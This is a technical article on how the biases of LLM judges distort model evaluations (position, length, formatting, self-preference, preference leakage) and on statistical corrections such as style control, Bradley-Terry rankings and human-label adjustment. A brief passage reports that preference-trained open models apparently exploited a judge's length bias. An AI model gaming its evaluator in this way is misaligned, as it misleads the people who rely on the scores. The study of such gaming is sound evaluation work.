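Random error alone can't make swapping the answers change the winner more than 50% of the time. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability *p* wherever it appears, two verdicts contradict each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. If the judge instead ignores the content and picks the first position with probability *q*, swapping the answers changes the winner with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Gemma's 78.8% would correspond to a *q* of about 0.88.

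When fewer than 50% of verdicts change after a swap, the changes could come from position bias or random error. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the two by also sending the original prompt twice. If 12% of verdicts change after a swap and 4% change when the prompt is repeated, they attribute 8 percentage points to position. The five 2026 language models in their study, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. However, one answer in each pair was already known to be better, so the choice may have been easier than one between answers from two closely matched models.

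Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These cost 37 times less than the 2026 language models and were more consistent when a prompt was repeated, but all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. A team that switches to them to save money therefore has to check for position bias again.

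### Random order or both orders

Counting a win only if it holds in both orders takes twice as many calls as showing the answers once in random order. It hardly changes the expected win rate, because a split verdict gives each model half a point, as random order would on average. But the second call makes the score less noisy and shows which verdicts depend on the order, so it is worth making when the prompt set is small or a developer wants to act on individual verdicts.

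Neither method recovers the information lost to position bias. Suppose a judge decides by position on 40% of prompts and by quality on the rest. A model that would win 70% of comparisons on quality alone will score 62% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%), so the two models will seem closer in quality than they are.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested several corrections on 400 MT-Bench comparisons with human verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points. When the prompt also asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning, the gain was 7.5 points for Gemini (to 71.0%) and 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 (to 69.5%). Gemini cost about 0.1 cents per comparison and Claude about 1.5 cents.

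Part of these gains may come from the fact that the human verdicts include ties, and counting the judge's contradictory verdicts as ties will match more of them. An evaluator who only needs to know which of two answers is better may see a smaller improvement.

### AlpacaEval's correction for length

AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline. Its early version favoured models that wrote more. Dubois and colleagues corrected this by estimating what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

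P(model wins) = logistic(*s* + φ × tanh(*d* / σ) + *a* × *g*)

The first term, *s*, is the model's strength relative to the baseline. In the second term, *d* is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the estimated effect of length on the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so increasing an already large difference has little further effect. In the third term, *g* is how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and *a* adjusts for how the model's results vary with that difficulty. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns the total into a probability.

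To calculate the corrected win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose *s* is −0.4, φ is 0.8, the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the third term is zero. The total is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the answer was favored only because it was longer.

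To test the correction, the team told each model to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible:

| Model | Raw win rate: wordy / normal / brief | Corrected win rate: wordy / normal / brief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 preview (the baseline) | 64.3 / 50.0 / 22.9 | 51.6 / 50.0 / 41.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 / 15.7 / 9.2 | 30.3 / 25.3 / 18.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 / 18.3 / 13.7 | 23.2 / 23.7 / 23.0 |

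Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4's raw win rate by 14 points but its corrected rate by less than two. Claude still gained from being wordy after the correction. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a very short answer can leave out things the user needs.

The correction particularly affected open-weight models. A version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places, while the models that fell furthest were open-weight ones trained on preferences. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

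The method uses verdicts the evaluator already has, so it needs no further calls to the judge, but it assumes that users want the models compared at equal length. If a model writes longer answers because it explains more, and users value the explanations, the correction wrongly lowers its score. Dubois and colleagues also found that answers with hardly any content could still score far too high, so evaluators should read a sample of the winning answers.

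### Whether length bias has disappeared

In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. They suggest that length matters much less in practice than it did two model generations ago, but caution that they used only one judge prompt and one measure.

A plain correlation with length can't separate bias from quality. If the longer answers in a test are better because they contain more, a fair judge will show a positive correlation. If they are slightly worse, a judge biased toward length may show none, because the two effects cancel out. It is also surprising that the correlations for all 21 judges were so close to zero, because the judges agreed with people on about 80% to 85% of the comparisons without ties, and people tend to prefer longer answers. The way the team combined the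 two answer orders may have hidden a positive correlation.

Experiments that change the length and keep the content fixed tell a different story. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so a fair judge should have called a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, next to the correlations from Norman and colleagues:

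| Judge | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The judges that most strongly preferred longer answers in the experiment show no such preference in the correlations. Soumik also cut 25 answers short, and every judge preferred the complete version in at least 88% of those pairs. The judges can therefore detect missing content, but three of them also favour extra length that adds no content.

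A judge can also be biased against padding, as Claude Sonnet 4's negative score suggests. Padding the worse of two answers won't reveal this bias, because the judge will still pick the better one. Lukassen and colleagues therefore pad the better answer as well. Even in that test, some changed verdicts may be fair, because the two answers are equally correct and differ mainly in clarity, which padding reduces.

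Another option is to equalise the lengths before judging. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested this by having models rewrite their summaries until they were within 10% of a target length. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs before the rewriting and about 57% after it. The remaining difference in length averaged about one word, so the 57% probably reflects something other than length. This method takes up to 100 attempts per summary, and it tests answers that the models would not normally give. For chat models, the regression is usually the better choice.

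### Formatting, tone and Arena's style control

Judges can also favour headings, bold text and lists. Soumik gave five judges the same content both as plain prose and with formatting. The preference for the formatted version, on the same scale from −1 to +1, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Some of this could be a fair preference for text that is easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

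Tone can also bias a judge. When Lukassen and colleagues had the better answer rewritten in an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. An evaluator who uses such a model to compare a chat model that has a cheerful tone with one that has a dry tone could easily get the wrong result.

*Style Outweighs Substance* reports that judge models' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A developer who tunes a model to score well with a judge model may therefore improve little except its style.

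Removing the formatting before judging is simple, but it can ruin a table or a code listing. Arena estimates the effect of style instead, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain. Its standard ranking gives each model a strength, and the difference between two strengths determines how likely each model is to win. Style control adds terms for the differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists:

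P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + …)

Here β is a model's strength, *z* is a difference in style and γ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. For length, *z* is the difference divided by the combined length of both answers. A 20-token difference gives a *z* of about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. The regression estimates the strengths and the style effects together, and Arena ranks the models by strength alone. The same formula works with a judge's verdicts in place of votes.

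LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced style control to the site's rankings. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emoji count and emotional tone to the list of features.

Style control has the same weakness as AlpacaEval's correction, since both rely on differences that happen to occur in the data. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and often better, and the regression can't separate the effects of length and quality on the vote. Tests like Soumik's can separate them, because the experimenter decides what changes. But these tests only show that a judge is biased, while the regression produces a corrected ranking. Evaluators can publish the raw and corrected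 rankings together, so that readers who like long, formatted answers can use the raw one.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge may give its own answers high scores because it is biased or because the answers are good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 gave its own answers an average of 4.88 and other models' answers 3.79, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave its own 3.75 and the others 4.65. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. As the title indicates, labels that tell a judge who wrote an answer can raise or lower its scores, so evaluators should hide the models' names from judges as well as from people.

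To measure a judge's self-preference, researchers have to hold answer quality fixed. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted reference score for each answer from the score that the judge gives its own answer. If the reference score is 7 and the judge gives itself 8, the bias is one point. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes questions that the judge got wrong and compares how often the judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a similar wrong answer from another model. A judge that can't solve the problem may choose either wrong answer, so only the extra votes for its own count as self-preference.

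Awuni and colleagues studied judges' related bias towards models of the same family, using 194 prompts and judges that never saw their own answers. Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other models' answers confuses bias with answer quality. This comparison put Qwen's bias at 16 points and Yi's at about zero, mainly because Qwen's answers were the best in the study and Yi's were the worst.

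They therefore compared the support that the same answers received from different judges. The differences come from unrounded figures:

| Family | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

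The average of 6.7 points hardly changed when the judges ran at 16-bit instead of 4-bit precision. Adding human verdicts as a measure of quality didn't weaken the effect either, although the two people whose verdicts the team used agreed on only 66.5% of the items.

Familiar wording may explain much of judges' preference for text from their own model family. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it per token as text from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because good writing may also be more predictable to a judge.

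Position bias can hide family preference. Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order, so those pairs showed no family preference. On the pairs where the judges were consistent, the family effect was 21 points. That figure may be too high for judges in general, because the consistent pairs are not a random sample, but it suggests that 6.7 points may understate the problem.

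An advantage of 6.7 points can easily change a close ranking, since neighbouring models in AlpacaEval's top ten were typically about one point apart. It matters less when the models' scores are further apart. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against the GPT-4 baseline, while GPT-4 gave it 32.7% and Claude gave it 28.2%. All three judges still ranked the five models in the same order.

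### Models trained on the judge's answers

A judge can favor an open-weight model from outside its own family, because developers often train open models on another company's outputs. The BELLE team, for example, used ChatGPT both to write training data and to grade the results. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that this overlap can inflate a score even if none of the test prompts were in the training data.

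In one study, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, the "student", on each model's answers. Each of the three large models then judged the students. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above their average of 50%, which counts as 20% leakage. The score for a pair of judges is the average of the leakage figures for their two students. Because both judges see the same answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

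| How the model that wrote the training data relates to the judge | Leakage |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These figures are for GPT-4o and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, leakage was close to zero, perhaps because those two judges tend to favor similar answers. Leakage was strongest on subjective questions and weakest on mathematics, and it grew with the share of training data that came from the judge. It was only 5.2% when the large models chose between answers for the training data instead of writing them.

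The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, so asking a judge whether its student wrote an answer won't reveal leakage. A small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time, which suggests that the students had learned their teachers' style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

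Li and colleagues also tried to correct GPT-4's verdicts on human-judged pairs in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 points higher when people preferred the other model's answer than when they preferred the GPT-4-trained model's. Neither adding a warning to the prompt nor paraphrasing the answers helped. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the difference to 15.6 points, and adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. The score adjustment needs extra data and has to be repeated for each new judge.

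Choosing a judge unrelated to any of the candidates is simpler, but developers rarely disclose all their training data. An evaluator who can't rule out a connection can score the models again with a judge from another family and compare the results. If one model's score drops sharply with the second judge while the others' scores stay about the same, the first judge may have favoured that model.

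### Panels of judges

In 2024, Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of diverse models, and found that the panel could outperform individual judges. A majority vote is more accurate than a single good rater if the raters err independently, but judge models often make the same mistakes.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) is an audit that measured how strongly the errors of a panel's votes are correlated. It used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, and other datasets. The first panels were made by running one judge several times. On a scale where 0 means independent votes and 1 means identical ones, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

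With correlated errors, extra votes add very little. The audit assumes that the judge's chance of being right varies from item to item, following a beta distribution. If the average accuracy is *p* and the correlation is ρ, the distribution's two parameters are *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, with *s* = 1/ρ − 1. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, this predicts the following accuracy for a majority of three:

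| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% |
| 0.7 | 80.5% |

The predictions fitted the real panels well, with a median error of 0.8 points on LLMBar, compared with 7.8 points for predictions that assumed independence. The audit's own example is a poor illustration because a majority vote can't be expected to help a judge that is wrong more often than right. Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. If its errors had been independent, the majority would have done worse than a single vote.

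Mixing models from different families doesn't make their errors independent either. The mixed panels in the audit were also less accurate than independent judges would be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges on a labelling task. Such a panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes, by the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) with *n* = 9 and ρ = 0.39. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. The figure may differ for chat answers, but a unanimous panel is clearly weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes.

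The audit also tested debates, in which two judges exchange arguments before a final verdict. Pairing Qwen3 4B with the much stronger GLM-5.1 raised accuracy on LLMBar by 24 points, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone reached 90.0%, so the debate took more computation without improving on the better judge. The software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and did not log these cases, so some of the improvement may not come from the debate.

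Upgrading the judge does not reliably correct its errors. In the audit, moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B clearly improved accuracy on two of the four datasets, but no later step up to 32B brought a clear improvement, and neither did any step between four successive MiniMax releases. Stronger judges were less biased, but even MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers swapped places. The best judge also depended on the dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM's general requests, and mimo-v2-pro on votes from Chatbot Arena.

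A panel is more useful against family preference than against random error, because judges from different families don't all favour the same candidate. The mix of families has to be balanced. When Awuni and colleagues used panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes differed from those of a panel with all four families. Three judges from unrelated families are a reasonable choice for an important close comparison, though they require three times as many calls. The evaluator should publish each judge's scores as well as the combined result, so readers can see whether a model's lead depends on a single judge.

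## Ranking models and stating the uncertainty

The simplest way to turn verdicts into a ranking is to compare every model with the same baseline and rank the models by win rate. A model that beats the baseline on 290 of 500 prompts has a win rate of 58%.

Win rates are not comparable when models have faced different opponents. On a voting site, a new model may win half its comparisons against strong rivals, while an old one wins 60% against weak ones. The Bradley-Terry model, published by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952, allows for this. It is Arena's style-control formula without the style terms, and β again stands for a model's strength:

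P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A program finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Suppose A beats B on 60 of 100 prompts, and B beats C on 60 of 100. A 60% win rate corresponds to a difference in strength of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, so A is 0.81 stronger than C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. The prediction can fail if C is good at exactly what A is bad at, because a single strength score per model can't represent that.

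When every pair of models is compared on the same prompts, it hardly matters whether the models are ranked by win rate or by Bradley-Terry strength. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ranked 18 models with 12 judges in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* and found that the two methods gave mostly the same order.

Single grades are harder to combine. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, ranking the models by average grade gave a rank correlation of 0.56 with Arena. When Gao and colleagues turned the grades into comparisons, so that the answer with the higher grade won each prompt, the correlation rose to 0.88. Weaker judges tend to give most answers nearly the same grade, and averaging hides the small differences. But this conversion isn't a safe default, because it lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.27 when Mixtral 8x7B was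 the judge on Arena-Hard's prompts.

### What a gap on Arena means

Arena puts Bradley-Terry strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−((R_A − R_B) / 400))

All the top 15 models in Arena's (2026) November 22 text ranking are proprietary, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first. In an Arena listing with margins of error, Gemini has 1526 points, plus or minus 10. The highest open-weight model, Kimi K3, is 20th with 1487, plus or minus 4.

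The 39-point gap means that people are expected to prefer Gemini's answer in 55.6% of comparisons. If the two models' margins of error are independent, the gap could be anywhere from 28 to 50 points, which corresponds to 54% to 57% of comparisons. The ranking also depends on the task, since Kimi K3 entered the website code ranking in first place.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newer model, has 1485 points from just under 4,000 votes, with a margin of 10 points. Arena ranks it 24th but gives a range from 9th to 50th, so it isn't yet clear from the votes whether it is better at everyday chat than its predecessor. Rankings also depend on whether Arena adjusts for style. In a listing without style control, which has fewer votes and so is probably older, the highest open-weight model is one from Xiaomi, in 11th place with 1491 points.

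### How much a win rate varies by chance

A different sample of prompts would give a slightly different win rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated samples, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For a win rate *p* on *n* prompts, its margin either way is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Near a win rate of 50%, this gives the following margins:

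| Prompts | Margin either way |
|---|---|
| 80 | 11.0 points |
| 500 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 2,500 | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts. With MT-Bench's 80 opening questions, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons against a rival may be no better than that rival.

Comparing two models through a shared baseline combines the errors of both comparisons. Suppose A wins 55% against the baseline and B wins 50%, on 500 prompts each, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. If the results are independent, the margin on the difference is 4.4 × √2, or 6.2 points, so A's 5-point lead could be chance. In a direct comparison on 500 prompts, A would be expected to win about 55%, with a margin of only 4.4 points, so a direct comparison is better for choosing between the last two candidates.

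Both models answer the same prompts, so their results are not fully independent. Bootstrapping accounts for this. A program draws 500 prompts at random from the original 500, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates every score. It does this at least 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

The program should draw whole prompts rather than single verdicts. A judge that sees 500 prompts in both orders gives 1,000 verdicts, but if its two verdicts on each prompt always match, the second 500 add no information. Treating all 1,000 as independent would wrongly reduce the margin of error from 4.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

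Ranking many models also creates many chances to find a false difference. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and a test with a 5% false positive rate would find a difference in about two of them. An evaluator who plans to report every significant difference therefore needs a stricter threshold than someone comparing two models chosen in advance.

### Why rank correlation flatters a benchmark

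Developers often support a benchmark by reporting its rank correlation with Arena. The usual measure is Spearman's:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models but swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Every model is one place off, so Σ*d*² is 20 and the correlation is 98.5%, even though all ten of those neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. If the benchmark instead reverses the top five models and gets the rest right, the correlation is still 97%.

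Twenty models form 190 pairs. Most of these pairs are easy to rank, so mistakes on the close ones have little effect on the measure.

Li and colleagues, who built Arena-Hard, therefore also measured separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. They compared three benchmarks on 20 models, using Arena's English-language ranking from April 2024 as the standard. Kendall's tau in the table is the share of model pairs that a benchmark ranks in the same order as Arena minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. If there are no ties, the number of reversed pairs can be calculated from tau.

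| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 89.9% | 91.9% | 93.2% |
| Kendall's tau | 64.2% | 77.9% | 80.0% |
| Reversed pairs, out of 190 | About 34 | About 21 | About 19 |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |

By Spearman correlation, MT-Bench is only about three points behind Arena-Hard. But it separates just 43 of the 190 model pairs, compared with 166 for Arena-Hard. A developer who uses MT-Bench to compare two versions of a model will usually get no clear answer.

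Separability is a strict measure because it requires that two intervals not overlap. With margins of 4.4 points, that takes a gap of 8.8 points, although a gap of 6.2 would be significant if the results were independent. High separability also doesn't mean the order is right, as the random WildChat prompts showed.

Li and colleagues combined the two properties into a "confidence agreement" score. A pair of models scores 1 if the benchmark and Arena both separate them and rank them in the same order, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate them. The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 26.6% for MT-Bench. Arena separates 85.8% of pairs, so no benchmark could score higher than that by this definition. The published averages therefore probably leave out pairs that Arena couldn't separate.

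### Where the 98.6% comes from

The abstract of the Arena-Hard paper reports a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings, which is higher than the 93.2% in the table above because it comes from matching the benchmark and the human standard much more closely. Li and colleagues replaced Arena's general English ranking with its ranking for hard English prompts, which raised the Spearman correlation to 96.7%. Applying style control to both the judge's verdicts and the human votes raised it to 98.6%.

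Matching the two makes sense for a benchmark of hard prompts, but the figure only measures how well Arena-Hard predicts votes on difficult requests after an adjustment for length and formatting. Arena-Hard without style control reached 94.9% against the same style-controlled human ranking, compared with 90.7% for MT-Bench and 88.1% for AlpacaEval.

Dubois and colleagues, who developed AlpacaEval, reported that controlling for length raised its correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The WildBench paper reported correlations of 0.98 for its own pairwise scores and 0.95 for its single grades, compared with 0.91 for Arena-Hard and 0.89 for AlpacaEval. The WildBench figures are Pearson correlations, which compare scores instead of ranks, and the 0.98 for pairwise scores covers only top-ranking models.

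AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena's ranking is 0.98, 0.92, 0.89 or 0.88, depending on who measured it, and each team's headline figure favours its own benchmark. These figures could all be correct, because the models, the measure and the version of Arena's ranking differ, but for the same reason a reader can't compare two benchmarks by taking each correlation from its own paper.

Gao and colleagues made a more controlled comparison by using the same 18 models throughout. When GPT-4o judged by simply picking the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.94 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.88 on AlpacaEval's. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight judge, did about as well, with 0.93 and 0.90. Under Arena-Hard's official method, the judge rates how strongly it prefers an answer on a five-point scale. This lowered Llama's correlation on Arena-Hard's prompts from 0.93 to 0.84, so simply picking the better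 answer is safer.

### Closely matched models

Gao and colleagues also calculated Kendall's tau without the easy pairs, using only models whose Arena ratings were close. They left out pairs with overlapping confidence intervals because people couldn't tell those models apart. Tau fell sharply for almost every judge and set-up. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, it dropped by 25 points when the Arena ratings differed by no more than about 40 points.

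If tau starts at 0.75, as it did for GPT-4o's plain pairwise verdicts on all pairs, a drop of that size doubles the share of reversed pairs from one in eight to one in four. Forty points is also about the current gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3. A benchmark with an excellent overall correlation could therefore easily reverse the order of two models that far apart.

All these studies use Arena as the human standard. A perfect correlation would mean the benchmark reproduces the preferences of Arena's voters, including their taste for technical puzzles and any mistakes they fail to notice. Arena-Hard's prompts come from the same site, which makes the benchmark even more similar to Arena. A company whose users are nurses or lawyers learns little from the third digit of such a correlation, and would do better to compare the benchmark's ranking of a few models with the preferences of its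 own staff.

### Why more verdicts don't remove a bias

A larger prompt set reduces chance error but not the judge's biases. Arena adds terms for length and style to the Bradley-Terry formula. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that adding such terms can't remove a judge's biases without human labels if each item has its own quality and a fixed style.

Suppose a judge prefers an elaborate answer, A, to a terse one, B, and the preference corresponds to a difference of 0.6 in strength. A may be 0.6 better, or the two may be equally good and the judge may add 0.6 for elaboration. Any split in between fits the verdicts equally well, and comparing A and B with more answers doesn't resolve this. The program still returns a "corrected" score, but the score depends on an assumption, usually that quality and style are unrelated.

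The correction helps when that assumption is true. Xu and colleagues made elaboration independent of quality in a set of 30 answers of known quality. In tests on these answers, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that Llama 3.1 8B identified from 0.50 to 0.82. On two other datasets, where the better answers tended to be longer, the correction made the ranking worse. It made no difference for the strongest judges, which showed little bias in this test.

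The proof doesn't apply directly to Arena's style control, because a chat model's answers vary in length from one prompt to the next. That variation lets the regression estimate the effect of length, although the estimate may still include differences in quality. To determine how much of the effect is bias, Xu and colleagues recommend showing the judge the same content in two styles, or using at least ten answers with trusted labels to test whether the correction improves the ranking.

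### Correcting a judge with human labels

Human labels can correct a judge's errors even if nobody knows what causes them. Suppose a judge compares models X and Y each with a baseline, and ties aren't allowed. If people judged every answer, X would win 50% of the time and Y 46%. The judge correctly labels 85% of X's wins and 85% of its losses. For Y, it correctly labels 92% of the wins but only 75% of the losses, perhaps because Y's bad answers are long and neatly formatted.

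| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 50% | 46% |
| Wins that the judge recognises | 0.85 × 50 = 42.5% | 0.92 × 46 = 42.3% |
| Losses that it mistakes for wins | 0.15 × 50 = 7.5% | 0.25 × 54 = 13.5% |
| **Win rate that it reports** | **50%** | **56%** |

The judge puts Y six points ahead of X, although people prefer X. Its rates of agreement with people wouldn't reveal this error, because they are similar for both models (85% of X's results and 83% of Y's).

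The error can be undone if its size is known. Let θ be the true win rate, *p* the rate that the judge reports, *q*₁ the share of wins it recognises and *q*₀ the share of losses it recognises. The reported wins are the true wins it recognises plus the losses it gets wrong:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

For Y, this is (0.558 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.308 / 0.67, or 46%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who proposed it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test.

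The evaluator has to measure the two rates separately for each model. Applying X's rates to Y would give 58%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 56%. Using the average of the two models' rates for both would give 52% for Y and 44% for X, widening the false lead. The rates can also differ between scenarios, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version of the correction that allows for this. According to the paper, most existing pipelines either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or rely on rough fixes.

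Even a judge with the same error rates for every model shrinks the gaps between their scores. The measured gap is the true gap times (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), so when *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both 0.85, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 7. The models stay in the right order, but a real difference is more likely to look like chance.

The correction is useless when *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is close to zero. Suppose a model's answers are correct 90% of the time, and a judge accepts 95% of the correct ones and 85% of the wrong ones. The judge agrees with people 87% of the time, but *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is only 0.10, and dividing by it multiplies any error in the reported rate by ten. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about such judges, which seem accurate because they accept nearly everything and the model is usually right.

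### The uncertainty of the correction

The rates come from a limited number of human labels, so the corrected score is uncertain even with unlimited judge verdicts. Its variance is approximately:

[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀) / *m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁) / *m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of judge verdicts, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of human-labelled losses and wins. Adding judge verdicts shrinks only the first term. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot of about ten wins and ten losses, then collecting more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

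They also give an atypical example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge mistakes 30% of losses for wins and reports a 30% win rate, so the corrected win rate is zero. The method cuts off the half of the interval that would fall below zero. If the same judge reported a 50% win rate, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

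Prediction-powered inference uses the same two kinds of data, but the evaluator starts with the human win rate on the labelled prompts and adjusts it according to how the judge's verdicts on those prompts differ from its verdicts on the unlabelled ones.

Suppose Y has answered 5,000 prompts and people have labelled a random 200 of them. On those 200, people prefer Y 92 times (46%) and the judge prefers it 112 times (56%). On the other 4,800, the judge prefers it 55.8% of the time. The estimate is 46% + (55.8% − 56%) = 45.8%. The judge's bias affects both of its percentages, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. If the judge had preferred Y on 60% of the other prompts, that would suggest the labelled prompts happened to be harder for Y, and the estimate would rise to 50%.

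A tuned version multiplies the adjustment in brackets by a number, λ, which is smaller when the judge's verdicts predict human ones poorly. When λ is zero, the estimate uses only the human labels.

The margins below are for Y, with 200 human labels and a very large number of judge verdicts:

| Method | Expected result | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55.8% | Almost none, but wrong by 10 points |
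| 200 human labels alone | 46% | 6.9 points |
| Correction by error rates | 46% | 7.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 46% | 5.6 points |
| The same, tuned | 46% | 5.1 points |

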